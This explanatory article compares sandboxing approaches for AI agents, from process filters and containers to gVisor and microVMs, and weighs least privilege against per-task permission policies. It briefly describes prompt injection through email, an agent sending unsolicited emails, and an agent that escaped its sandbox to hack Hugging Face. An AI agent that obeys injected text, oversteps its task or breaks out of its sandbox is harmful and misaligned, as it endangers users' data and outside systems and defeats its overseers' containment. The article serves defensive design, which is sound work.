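# Code Interpreters, Shells and Virtual Desktops for AI Agents: Power, Isolation and Cost

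## Three ways to give an AI agent a computer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file or clicking a button. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Agents write and test programs, analyse spreadsheets, fill in web forms and sort e-mail. To do this, they need a computer, and developers usually give them one of three kinds. A *code interpreter* runs programs in one language, usually Python. A *shell environment* runs whatever commands the agent types. A *virtual desktop* is a complete computer with a graphical interface, which the agent views through screenshots and controls with mouse and keyboard input.

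The choice of environment affects how much an agent can get done, how long the work takes and what it costs. The damage that a mistake or an attack can do depends on both the environment and the barrier between it and the rest of the world.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text and cannot run anything. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), which describes how OpenAI gave its models a computer, stresses that a model "using a tool" only proposes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and its inputs. A separate program, the *harness*, reads that message and runs the tool. Harnesses have grown into substantial pieces of software, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) credits many of the largest gains in agents' reliability to changes made around the model, without changing the model itself.

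A user might upload a sales database and ask which products sold less this quarter. In OpenAI's hosted version, the harness first assembles the model's context, which is everything the model will read: the question, the conversation so far and instructions for the available tools. The model responds with one or more shell commands, such as one that lists the tables in the database. The harness sends the commands to the agent's computer and adds their output to the context for the next call to the model. The model can then use the table names to propose a query for the relevant rows. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without any commands. Some commands print far more than the model can usefully read, so the model sets an output limit for each one. If the output is too long, the harness returns the beginning and end, with a note of what it cut from the middle.

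On a desktop the loop is the same, except that the agent gets pictures back. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for desktop control, Claude never connects to the desktop directly. The developer's application receives a request, such as a click at certain coordinates, turns it into a real mouse event, captures the result and returns it. Claude can also send several actions at once, such as clicking on a search box, typing a phrase and taking a screenshot. The application then has to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click would go into whichever window had the cursor. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds by default to keep a stuck agent from running up a bill.

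The harness normally runs outside the agent's environment. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement in software that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test agents. The harness sends commands into the environment, and nothing starts there unless the harness starts it. This lets a developer log actions, refuse them or ask a person first. The control is coarse because a running program can open files and contact other machines without going through the harness again. The harness can inspect the program before it starts, but after that only the environment can restrict what it does.

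### What goes in and what comes back

An agent sends a code interpreter the text of a program and gets back any printed output, error messages and files. For example, an agent with a table of rainfall figures might send fifteen lines of Python that compute monthly averages and draw a chart, and get back twelve numbers and an image file. OpenAI's version keeps the files a user uploads alongside those the programs generate. Code interpreters normally have no network access, so the agent can use only the data and software already there.

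A shell takes a typed command, which names a program and what it should work on, and returns the text that the program prints. Much of what the command does may not appear in that text. It can install software, rename a thousand files or start a web server that keeps running after the command returns. Xu and colleagues contrast the shell with OpenAI's older code interpreter, which executes only Python, while the shell can also run Go or Java programs and start a server. With Python installed, a shell can do nearly everything a code interpreter does, because Python is itself a program that the shell can start.

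An agent controls a virtual desktop through mouse and keyboard actions, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. The desktop returns a screenshot, from which the model has to work out whether the action had the intended effect. Anthropic's reference desktop consists of a virtual display, a window manager and panel, applications such as Firefox and LibreOffice, and code that turns the model's requests into mouse and keyboard input. Anthropic defines 17 actions for it, while OpenAI's equivalent tool has nine, including clicking, dragging and waiting. Virtual desktops are useful because they let agents operate software that has no API (an interface for other programs). OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives the examples of other companies' dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy work.

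One machine can offer all three ways of acting. Anthropic's introductory example gives Claude a desktop, a shell and a text editor. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate desktops mainly by writing code that controls the interface, with direct clicking and typing as the alternative.

### Kernels, sandboxes and hijacked agents

Whichever way an agent acts, its programs depend on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and running processes. To read the disk, an ordinary program has to send the kernel a request, known as a *system call*. For example, when a Python program opens a file of sales figures, it makes a system call with the file's name, and the kernel opens the file only if the program is allowed to read it.

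*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an early form of this arrangement, with a supervisor as the forerunner of the kernel. The hardware checked every memory reference against a register that held the limits of the current program's memory. Only the supervisor, which ran with a special privilege bit switched on, could change that register, so other programs could not change their own limits.

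A *sandbox* is an environment with a boundary that limits what the code inside can read, change or reach. If an agent in a sandbox runs a command that deletes every file, it destroys the sandbox's copies, but the user's files on the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) survive as long as the boundary holds. The *attack surface* is all the code outside the boundary to which the code inside can send input, and any of it may contain a bug that the right input will trigger. Where sandboxed programs share the host's kernel, a flaw in how that kernel opens files could let them escape. The harness is also part of the attack surface because it reads the sandbox's output. UK AISI raises the possibility that a future agent could try to attack the harness's Python code from inside the sandbox.

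People have long run untrusted programs in sandboxes, but an agent that is trustworthy at the start of a task can become untrustworthy partway through. This can happen through *prompt injection*, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, file or screen as instructions. For example, an agent asked to summarize the day's e-mail might read a message that says to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address, and forward it. On a desktop, the text can also be inside an image. Anthropic trains Claude to resist such text and runs classifiers on the screenshots, but still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data.

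An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, cites a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, then looked up the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited e-mails. The cause hardly matters to someone designing a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that it fully controls everything inside the sandbox.

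### Power inside, strength of the boundary

An agent's environment has two separate properties. The agent's *power* is the set of programs it can run, files and sites it can reach, and accounts it can use. The *strength of the boundary* is how hard it is for code inside the environment to affect anything it wasn't given access to.

Power and isolation do not always go together in real products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs each session of its code interpreter in a dedicated microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Anthropic's reference desktop, which includes a browser and office suite, runs in an ordinary Docker container, which shares the host's kernel. The code interpreter is far less powerful but more strongly isolated. Developers can also change an environment's isolation without changing its power. OpenAI publishes a recipe for a Firefox desktop in a container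 and restricts it to local experiments on a trusted host. For a service open to users, it advises isolated hosts or virtual machines, which could run the same desktop.

Product terms are a poor guide to the underlying technology. OpenAI's documentation says its code interpreter runs in a "container", which it defines as a "fully sandboxed virtual machine". To an engineer, containers and virtual machines are different mechanisms with different attack surfaces.

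In practice, though, power and exposure tend to rise together. A desktop needs a display server, a window manager and large applications before the agent can do anything, and any of these can have flaws. Network access increases exposure more directly. Xu and colleagues note that agents may need it to fetch live data, call outside services or install packages, but that unrestricted access can expose information to outside websites or let agents affect systems they were not meant to touch. Accounts are perhaps the clearest case. An agent that books travel has to log in somewhere, and Anthropic warns that work in logged-in applications raises the risk of bad outcomes from prompt injection. A virtual machine doesn't remove this risk, because an agent signed in to its user's mailbox can still send mail from inside it.

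### The host side and the network side

Prasakis also names the two sides of a sandbox's boundary. The *south boundary* lies between the sandbox and the host. It protects the user's machine from an agent that might install malware or delete valuable files, so the threat runs only outwards from the sandbox. The *north boundary* lies between the sandbox and every other machine, including those on the internet. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from the agent. Threats run both ways across this boundary, since hostile text can come in and data can go out.

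Prasakis's own system, SideKernel, shows why one of these cannot replace the other. It runs the agent in a microVM, so an attack on the host has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. But the agent needs code to work on, so SideKernel shares the user's current folder with it. The agent can read, edit or delete anything in that folder without escaping the microVM, and if the network is open, it can send the contents anywhere. To protect the files from theft, SideKernel has a switch that blocks all outside traffic except the connection to Anthropic's servers, which Claude needs to run, but the agent can still delete them.

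Network controls can also fail. Prasakis recounts how an OpenAI agent found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and local network, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Least privilege, and the trouble with a fixed policy

The standard answer to how much power an agent should have is Saltzer and Schroeder's fifty-year-old principle of *least privilege*. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. In their airline example, the clerk who takes reservations can make and cancel bookings but cannot print a flight's passenger list, which is the boarding staff's job.

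Another principle in the same paper is to start from no access and add permissions one by one. Mistakes are easier to notice this way, because a missing permission usually causes a refusal that somebody complains about, while a missing prohibition allows unintended access that may go unnoticed for years.

Least privilege assumes that someone knows the job in advance. That is reasonable for a payroll program, but a general-purpose agent gets a new job with every request, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the right policy is unknown until the task is known. Many developers respond by giving the agent access to everything. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) found that agents built on open-source software such as OpenClaw had the same shell, the same access to credentials and the same ability to launch further agents whether they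 were asked to summarise a document or deploy code. They put the excess at fifteen times what the task required.

Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a tool that sends money. An agent needs the tool when a user asks it to refund last week's payment, but not when a user asks for a summary of the inbox, where having the tool only adds a risk of theft. A fixed policy must either permit or forbid the tool, so it will be wrong for one of these users. Even a policy written just for the refund is too loose if it only lists the permitted tools, because the agent could then send any amount to any account. The correct recipient and amount are in the transaction history, which the agent has not read when it starts.

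The proposed remedy is to have a second language model write a policy for each request. This model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so hostile web pages and e-mails never reach it. Its policy can make later permissions depend on earlier results. For example, it can require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow it to send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in that list. On two sets of test tasks, agents under these policies completed about as many tasks as unrestricted agents, to within a few percent. Even with the agent fully hijacked, the policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in one set (AgentDojo) and 62–85% in the other (Toolathlon).

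*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) offers a historical explanation for why it is now practical to set permissions for each task. Companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, from which software can compute the permissions. A vague request will still produce a loose policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks prevented.

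A payment is also unusually easy to check because it has a recipient and an amount. A shell command can start almost any program, and a click is a pair of coordinates whose meaning depends on what is on the screen. Both give a rule about individual actions much less information to check, so security depends more on the boundary around the environment.

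## The isolation layers, from process limits to virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles the system calls made by a program inside. Suppose an agent has written a Python script that opens sales.csv. Python makes the same system call to open the file whether the script runs on a laptop or in a virtual machine in the cloud. Depending on the *isolation layer*, the mechanism that enforces the sandbox's boundary, that call may go straight to the host's kernel, pass through a filter first, or go to a different kernel.

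### An ordinary process

With no sandbox, the harness starts Python as an ordinary process under the user's account. When Python opens a file, it makes a system call, and the processor switches from user mode to kernel mode. Code running in kernel mode can control the hardware and read any program's memory. If the user's account is allowed to read that file, the kernel returns a number that Python uses to refer to the file.

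Because the kernel checks only the account, a script that can read the sales figures can also read the user's private keys without bypassing any protection. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI engineer on the design of agent sandboxes, describes two worse outcomes. An attacker who becomes *root*, the administrator, can read almost everything on the machine. One who exploits a kernel bug can run code in kernel mode and copy the memory of any process, including another customer's on a shared server. A process can also bring down the machine by starting copies of itself until nothing else can run. The advantage is that all software works and runs at full speed.

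### Rules enforced by the operating system

An operating system can restrict one process more tightly than the user who started it. On Linux, *seccomp* attaches a filter to a process, and the kernel runs the filter before each of that process's system calls. The filter can refuse whole types of call, but it can't single out calls that open sales.csv, because such a call contains only the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. With *Landlock*, another part of Linux, the kernel refuses to let a process open files outside a given list of folders. *bubblewrap* gives a program a view of the file system that contains only chosen folders, so files elsewhere seem not to exist. *Seatbelt* enforces a written policy inside the macOS kernel.

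*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a sandbox for agents on a developer's own machine. Landlock enforces rules the developer can fix in advance, such as which folders the agent may open. Other decisions depend on what the program does, such as which server it contacts. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the server's address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If it only approved the original call, another thread in the sandboxed program could change the address after the check.

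A command took about 6 milliseconds to run this way, 5 more than with no sandbox. The database server Redis handled as many requests per second with the sandbox as without it, within the variation between runs. Network messages that passed through the supervisor took 55 microseconds for a round trip instead of 20, but the delay is negligible for an agent that waits a tenth of a second or more for each model response. Python, Node and the test runner pytest worked unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

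Every call the filter permits still runs in the host's kernel, so an attacker with a working kernel exploit can escape. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from the threats they try to stop, and they recommend a microVM where hostile customers might share a machine. A stricter filter would expose less of the kernel but break more programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the paper on Amazon's microVM software, reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Bhardwaj points out that nobody can predict which calls an agent will need, so users may have to wait for an operator to loosen the filter.

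These restrictions are popular because they are lightweight. According to Prasakis, the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build all rely on the host's kernel or a language runtime for isolation. It is not entirely clear how much weaker this makes them. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less strongly than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because Seatbelt enforces its policy inside the kernel and the answer depends on the attack.

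### Containers

A container combines two more features of the Linux kernel. *Namespaces* give a group of processes its own file tree, network and list of running programs. *Control groups* limit the group's memory and processor time, which can stop a script that copies itself endlessly from taking over the machine. When Python opens sales.csv, the host's kernel looks up that name in the container's file tree and opens the file it finds there. Files elsewhere on the host have no path in that tree, so the script can't refer to them.

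Containers still share the host's kernel, however, so an attacker has the same target as with a restricted process. Docker, the best-known container software, applies a seccomp filter by default, and Agache and colleagues consider such filters the most important part of a container's security. Another common precaution is the *user namespace*, in which a process can be root inside the container without being root on the host. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that this may reduce security instead. Such a process can use kernel features that Linux normally reserves for administrators, and any of them may contain a bug.

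Most Linux software can run in a container, and programs can use a graphics processor through the host's driver if the operator allows it. But Docker itself is difficult to run safely inside an ordinary container because its background service, the *daemon*, needs broad powers over the kernel. Coding agents often need the daemon to build and start their own containers. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* gives this difficulty as the main reason the company's agent sandboxes use a microVM with a private daemon inside.

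On Wang and Zheng's workstation, a trivial command took roughly a quarter of a second in Docker, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. That delay would noticeably slow an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute if each one got a new container, but most of it disappears if the container stays open for the whole task. Redis in Docker reached about 76% of its normal throughput.

Containers can use little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gave models a general-purpose Linux container, and each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Running 512 at once took up 5% of a large server's memory. These figures include the agent's programs, so a container with a browser or a large software build would need much more.

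### gVisor's kernel in user space

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the *Sentry*, is an ordinary program that implements much of Linux. When Python tries to open sales.csv, gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry. If the file is in the Sentry's own temporary storage, the Sentry opens it without help. Otherwise, in the version that Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, examined, it asks a helper process called the *Gofer*, which opens the file on the host and passes it back.

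Because of this detour, the Sentry cannot call the host to open a file. At the time, the Sentry implemented 211 of Linux's 319 system calls using only 55 host calls, and a seccomp filter blocked all other calls to the host. An attacker therefore has to find a bug in the Sentry or the Gofer, and then a second one in the part of the host's kernel that the filter still exposes. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) stresses that a compromised sandbox remains bound by this filter and other barriers.

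The 2019 measurements gave gVisor a reputation for slowness. Opening and closing a file on the host took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. When the file was in the Sentry's own storage, it took 28 microseconds, 12 times as long. Importing Python libraries from the host was usually two to four times slower, and large downloads ran at about a third of the normal speed. But starting and removing a container took only slightly longer, 1.12 seconds instead of 1.01. gVisor's designers were also aiming for a small memory footprint of 15 MB.

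The slowdown depends heavily on how often a program makes system calls, and a script that spends a minute on arithmetic makes few. An account of gVisor's use at the Chinese company Ant (gVisor, 2021) reported that intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. Systrap, released two years later, made interception faster. gVisor's *Performance Guide* says that the slowdown mainly affects programs such as high-performance databases, which make system calls constantly.

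Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, which makes some of the delay from isolation less noticeable. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds when opening a network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files from start to finish was 20–40% slower. This is roughly consistent with the older results, since a program that reads one large file has to open it only once. A coding agent that searches thousands of small files could lose much more time than the healthcare agents did.

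gVisor also has compatibility limits. The 108 system calls it lacked in 2019 were mostly unusual, but Wang and Zheng still warn in 2026 that build tools may depend on subtle details of Linux that gVisor doesn't reproduce.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine uses hardware support in the processor to run a complete second kernel, called the *guest* kernel. Python's request to open sales.csv goes to this kernel, which looks up the file and checks permissions just as it would on a physical computer. If the guest already has the file's contents in memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise, the guest sends its virtual disk a request that contains block numbers but not the file's name. The processor switches from the guest to the host, where a program called the *virtual machine monitor* reads those blocks from a disk image and returns them.

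An attacker can thus take over the guest kernel and still control only the guest. To reach the host, they have to find a flaw in the monitor or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. A microVM makes this harder by having a small monitor. Agache and colleagues built Firecracker from about 50,000 lines of code, compared with 1.4 million in the older monitor QEMU. Firecracker emulates only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It also runs inside its own sandbox, which permits 24 system calls and 30 device commands. KVM, which has about 120,000 lines of code, is still exposed to attack.

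Firecracker offers no direct access to the host's folders because sharing a file system would expose much more of the host's kernel than providing numbered blocks of storage does. A sandbox that shares the user's working folder, as Prasakis's SideKernel does, gives up some of this protection for convenience.

In the 2020 paper, Firecracker could start running a customer's code in under 125 milliseconds, and a single server could create up to 150 microVMs a second. The monitor added about 3 MB of memory to each machine, beyond the guest's own. Disk access was slow, with a guest reaching only about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Network speed fell from 44 gigabits a second to about 15, though Amazon hadn't found this to be a limitation in production.

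These numbers don't apply to every microVM. Firecracker started quickly partly because it ran a minimal guest kernel, and the standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer. Docker uses its own virtual machine monitor and says its microVMs start "in seconds". It tells readers not to apply Firecracker's figures to them.

Almost any Linux program, including Docker, runs in a microVM because the guest kernel can offer every feature without exposing more of the host. Programs that need particular hardware are the exception. Firecracker offers no graphics processor and cannot run Windows without major changes. Other virtual machine monitors can give a whole graphics processor to one sandbox, but according to Bhardwaj, several sandboxes can share it only if the hardware and the manufacturer's driver support this.

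Research on agents in 2026 has found that memory is often a harder problem than speed. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested containers that each run inside a virtual machine with its own kernel. A trivial system call took 96 nanoseconds in these containers and 404 in an ordinary one, because the virtual machine's kernel handled the call itself, while the ordinary container's shared kernel had to apply protections against *side-channel attacks*, in which a program infers another's secrets from clues such as timing. But programs that accessed scattered locations in large amounts of memory ran up to 50% slower in the virtual machine, because the processor had to translate each memory address twice.

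Agents use memory in short bursts. Wu and colleagues cite peaks of up to 15.4 times the average within a second or two. Hosts usually give virtual machines memory in 2 MB blocks, which is faster than using 4 KB pages. While Claude Code worked on real software problems, these blocks wasted a mean of 23.3% extra memory. Reclaiming unused memory is slow because the host normally has to request it from the guest.

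Many developers rent virtual machines from a cloud company, so a microVM they start there runs inside another virtual machine. Each switch between guest and host must then also pass through the cloud company's software, and Wu and colleagues cite a 114% increase in start-up time. Their system, ParaCell, avoids the hardware support that makes nesting slow. In nested tests, it cut the estimated time for agent tasks by 24.8% compared with conventional virtual machines using 4 KB pages, but by only 1% compared with those using 2 MB blocks. Developers can therefore recover most of the lost time by using the larger blocks, although this wastes memory.

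### Full virtual machines

Opening sales.csv in a full virtual machine involves the same steps, but the monitor imitates a whole PC. QEMU supports more than 40 devices, including USB, video and sound, and each adds code that the guest can send input to. QEMU may also need up to 270 different system calls, so it is hard to confine with a strict filter.

A full virtual machine can run Windows, an unmodified Linux desktop or old software that requires specific hardware. In Amazon's tests, even a stripped-down QEMU took about twice as long to boot as a Firecracker process that was already configured, and it added about 131 MB of memory overhead per machine. Ordinary virtual machines typically took seconds to start. However, QEMU's disk was faster than Firecracker's and nearly matched the physical drive on large reads and writes.

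### Isolates and WebAssembly

A language runtime, the program that executes code in a particular language, can also provide the boundary. V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, can run many customers' programs in one process, each in an *isolate* with its own memory. *WebAssembly* is a compact instruction format that code in other languages can be compiled to. A WebAssembly program can reach only its own block of memory and call only the functions that the runtime gives it.

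A script in either environment cannot make the system call that opens sales.csv. It can reach the file only through a function the developer provides, and the developer can have that function return the file or a copy, or not provide it at all. This gives the developer precise control over what the code can reach, but it rules out much software, because shells, browsers and Python libraries with compiled parts are built to run on an operating system. Agache and colleagues rejected language-level isolation for Amazon's cloud because customers upload arbitrary Linux programs.

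An attacker has to find a bug in the runtime, but that bug may give access to every other program in the same process. Side channels are also a problem because the programs share one process's memory. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* describes runtimes as the thinnest isolation layer and the fastest to start. Unikraft has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells virtual machines, but Agache and colleagues also concede that running several customers in one process weakens resistance to side-channel attacks.

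### The layers compared

The table's start times for bubblewrap, Docker, gVisor and Firecracker are round figures from Wang and Zheng, and its memory figures for Firecracker and QEMU are from Agache and colleagues. The tests used different machines and workloads, so small differences mean little. For example, gVisor starts faster than Docker in the table, but Young and colleagues found it slightly slower than an ordinary container.

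| Layer | What an attacker must defeat to reach the host | What may not work | Start time | Added memory | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Nothing for the user's files; the kernel for full control | Nothing | About 1 ms | None | None |
| Operating-system rules | The host's kernel | Programs that need a forbidden call or folder | 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | Little | None measurable for Redis in Sandlock |
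| Docker container | The host's kernel | Docker inside the container | 300 ms | Little; about 50 MB in all for an idle agent | Redis throughput down 24% |
| gVisor | The Sentry or Gofer, then the host's kernel through a filter | Unusual system calls, some build tools | 200 ms | 15 MB by design in 2019 | File reads 20–40% slower in 2026; file opens 12–216 times slower in 2019 |
| Firecracker microVM | The monitor and its own sandbox, or KVM | Windows, graphics processors | 100 ms | 3 MB plus the guest | Small disk reads limited to 13,000 a second in 2020 |
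| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | A much larger monitor, or KVM | Very little | Typically seconds | 131 MB plus the guest | Small on large disk reads; more on small ones |
| Isolate or WebAssembly | The language runtime | Shells, browsers, ordinary Linux programs | Fastest of the sandboxes | No guest system | Varies with the runtime and program |

Operators can also combine layers. Firecracker puts a restricted process around a virtual machine, and some companies run isolates inside containers inside virtual machines. Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, argues for combining layers because no single technology covers all the threats from a coding agent that can run commands, change files and use the network. Each extra layer uses some time and memory and gives the operator more to maintain.

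### The case for microVMs

Bhardwaj argued for microVMs in his talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair on 1 July 2026. An ordinary process and a container both reach the host's kernel directly. gVisor puts the Sentry in between, but the Sentry also runs on the host's kernel, so an attacker who has defeated the Sentry can go on to attack the kernel. Finding and combining two bugs used to be much harder than finding one, but Bhardwaj expects this protection to weaken as models get better at both. He therefore wants a boundary that holds even after the agent has become root and taken over the kernel it runs on, and hardware virtualization is meant to provide one.

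He accepts that microVMs have drawbacks, including slower switches between guest and host, memory that is hard to reclaim, and trouble with graphics processors. But he argues that engineers can usually work around a performance problem, whereas a company that leaks its users' data may never regain their trust. He has also often seen teams try containers, gVisor and V8-based sandboxes, then find that their agents need a full Linux system. He suggests that founders start with microVMs and look elsewhere only if those don't meet their needs.

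There is good evidence that engineers can reduce the performance overhead. Amazon keeps a few microVMs booted in advance so that customers don't wait for one to start. If booting takes 125 milliseconds, one spare machine is enough for every eight requests a second. Bhardwaj describes restoring a prepared machine from a saved copy of its memory, which he says can take milliseconds. *TideSand* (2026) lists several systems that do similar things for agents. One of them, AgentZip, compresses a sandbox's memory while it waits for the model and restores it before the next command.

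The security argument for microVMs is sound but easy to overstate. A microVM's monitor also runs on the host's kernel, and KVM is part of that kernel, so escape is still possible, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. The advantage over gVisor is that microVMs expose less code and the processor helps enforce the isolation. The teams he describes switched to microVMs because they needed software that the lighter sandboxes couldn't run, which doesn't show that those sandboxes were insecure.

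gVisor's defenders would answer that an agent in gVisor also gets its own kernel, and gets it more cheaply. Google Cloud presented gVisor as having a lower fixed cost than a virtual machine, with memory that can grow and shrink as an ordinary program's does. That matters more for agents, with their sudden bursts, than it did for the web services of the time. Wu and colleagues confirm that gVisor can tell the host directly when it has freed memory. It can also run on a rented cloud machine without hardware virtualization, though its fastest method of intercepting calls relies on that hardware and runs poorly when nested. For an agent that mostly waits for a model and makes few system calls, gVisor may well be the better choice. Google Cloud acknowledged the price in slower system calls and poorer compatibility, and those are the very problems that a coding agent is likely to run into.

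Cloudflare, which runs its customers' code in isolates, argues that heavier units do not scale. This objection seems weaker when only memory is considered. At 50 MB each, a million idle agents in containers would need about 50 TB, or 25 servers with 2 TB each. If all of them reached 200 MB at once, they would need 100 such servers. Firecracker's monitor would add only about 3 MB per agent, although the guest kernel and its separate copies of files would add more. Amazon was already running hundreds or thousands of microVMs on each server in 2020. Cloudflare's argument is stronger for very short tasks. If an agent needs to run JavaScript for two milliseconds, even a 100-millisecond start takes fifty times as long as the work. A pool of waiting machines hides that delay but still uses computing resources.

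### Can a virtual machine hold a capable agent?

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) comments on a 2026 test in which an off-the-shelf virtual machine failed to contain a model specialised in cybersecurity. Running in a virtual machine therefore can't be assumed to be enough for the most capable models. The test is much weaker evidence about an ordinary agent that is sorting invoices, which has no reason to attack its sandbox and may lack the skill. It didn't measure how often such agents try to escape. A virtual machine still protects the host from their mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, and from most crude attacks. The result matters more for ordinary agents if an attacker can hijack them, or if general-purpose models acquire the same cybersecurity skills.

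It also does not show that microVMs fail. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes the tester as saying that the same agent could freeze a machine running Firecracker but could not escape, though it might have with more time. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it fits Bhardwaj's preference for a small monitor with few devices. The tester also warns that harmless-looking features, such as a display, add attack surface. This is a particular problem for virtual desktops, which need one.

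Even a perfect virtual machine would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack that followed Bhardwaj's talk. The technology news site The Stack reports that OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in an internal package service they had permission to use.

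## Code interpreters, which run one language in a closed environment

OpenAI's agents could exploit that package service because their sandbox was connected to it. A code interpreter normally has no such connection, but it can still do calculations, draw charts and analyze uploaded files.

### One call from start to finish

A developer adds the interpreter to the list of tools in a request, and the model decides whether to use it. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude runs code for long calculations, data analysis and simulations, but answers simple sums and unit conversions directly.

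In a sample call in the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a user asks for the mean and standard deviation of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Claude writes six lines of Python that use NumPy, a mathematics library, to compute and print both values. Anthropic's service runs the program in a container and returns the printed output, which includes 5.5 and about 2.87. It also returns an empty error message and the code 0, which means that the program finished normally. Claude reads these results and writes its answer. If the program had used a variable that didn't exist, the error message would have included its name, and Claude could have corrected the program and run it again. Google's *Code execution*, the equivalent tool for Gemini models, lets the model rewrite a failed program up to five times.

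The interpreter does the arithmetic reliably, but the model still has to choose the right calculation. NumPy's default formula treats the ten numbers as a whole population. If they were a sample from a larger population, the usual formula would give 3.03.

The developer's application uploads a file for analysis, and the service copies it into the container. A program can then read a million rows of sales and print twelve monthly totals, so the model doesn't have to read the rows. Xu and colleagues recommend this over pasting data into the prompt, because a very full prompt is expensive and hard for the model to navigate. Gemini's tool is less suitable for large files because its size limit depends on how much text the model can read at once.

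Programs can also create files, such as charts and spreadsheets. Anthropic gives each command an empty output folder and returns the files that the command leaves there. Anything saved elsewhere stays in the container. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the model's answer includes a reference to each new file, so that the application can offer a download link. OpenAI's and Google's models can also use the interpreter to examine images. If the dial in a photograph is too small to read, the model can write a program that crops and enlarges it.

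### Why agents began to act through code

Early agents usually requested actions in JSON, a structured data format, or in text with a fixed layout. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, in which each action is a Python program that can call the agent's tools as functions. An agent comparing hotel prices in twelve cities might need twelve JSON requests. With CodeAct, one program can loop through the cities, store the prices and print the lowest. Wang and colleagues also expected models to write Python well, because their training data included so much code, and to correct their mistakes with the help of Python's error messages.

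"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared 17 models' performance when they wrote their actions in Python, text or JSON. The test had 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, most of which required several tools. A model had up to ten turns per task, and its answer had to match the correct one exactly. The best performer, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with Python, 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON. Python produced the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models.

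The advantage was smaller when each action was a single tool call, which left no use for loops or stored results. Python was then the best format for only 8 of the 17 models, and the same version of GPT-4 was correct 82.7% of the time with JSON and 76.7% with Python. GPT-4's large gain on the longer tasks therefore probably came more from combining steps in one program than from familiarity with Python. Some of the gain may also have come from Python's ability to do arithmetic and sort text without calling a tool.

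Weaker models benefited much less. The best open-weight model solved 13.4% of the longer tasks with Python and 15.9% with JSON, a difference of two tasks. These models are now old, but the idea is still in use. In November 2025, Anthropic introduced *programmatic tool calling*, which lets a program in Claude's container call the developer's other tools, to save time and reduce the text the model has to process.

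### What persists between calls

An agent often writes several programs in a row, and a later one may need something from an earlier one. Suppose the first program spends twenty seconds loading sales.csv into a variable called *sales*. If the service keeps the same Python process running, the next program can use *sales* immediately. If it starts a new process in the same container, the file is still there but the variable is gone, so the next program has to load the data again. If it starts a new container, the file is gone too.

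OpenAI keeps files and variables while a container is active, and by default it reuses a container from earlier in the conversation. After 20 minutes without use, the container expires and OpenAI deletes its data permanently. OpenAI therefore advises developers to store anything important on their own systems.

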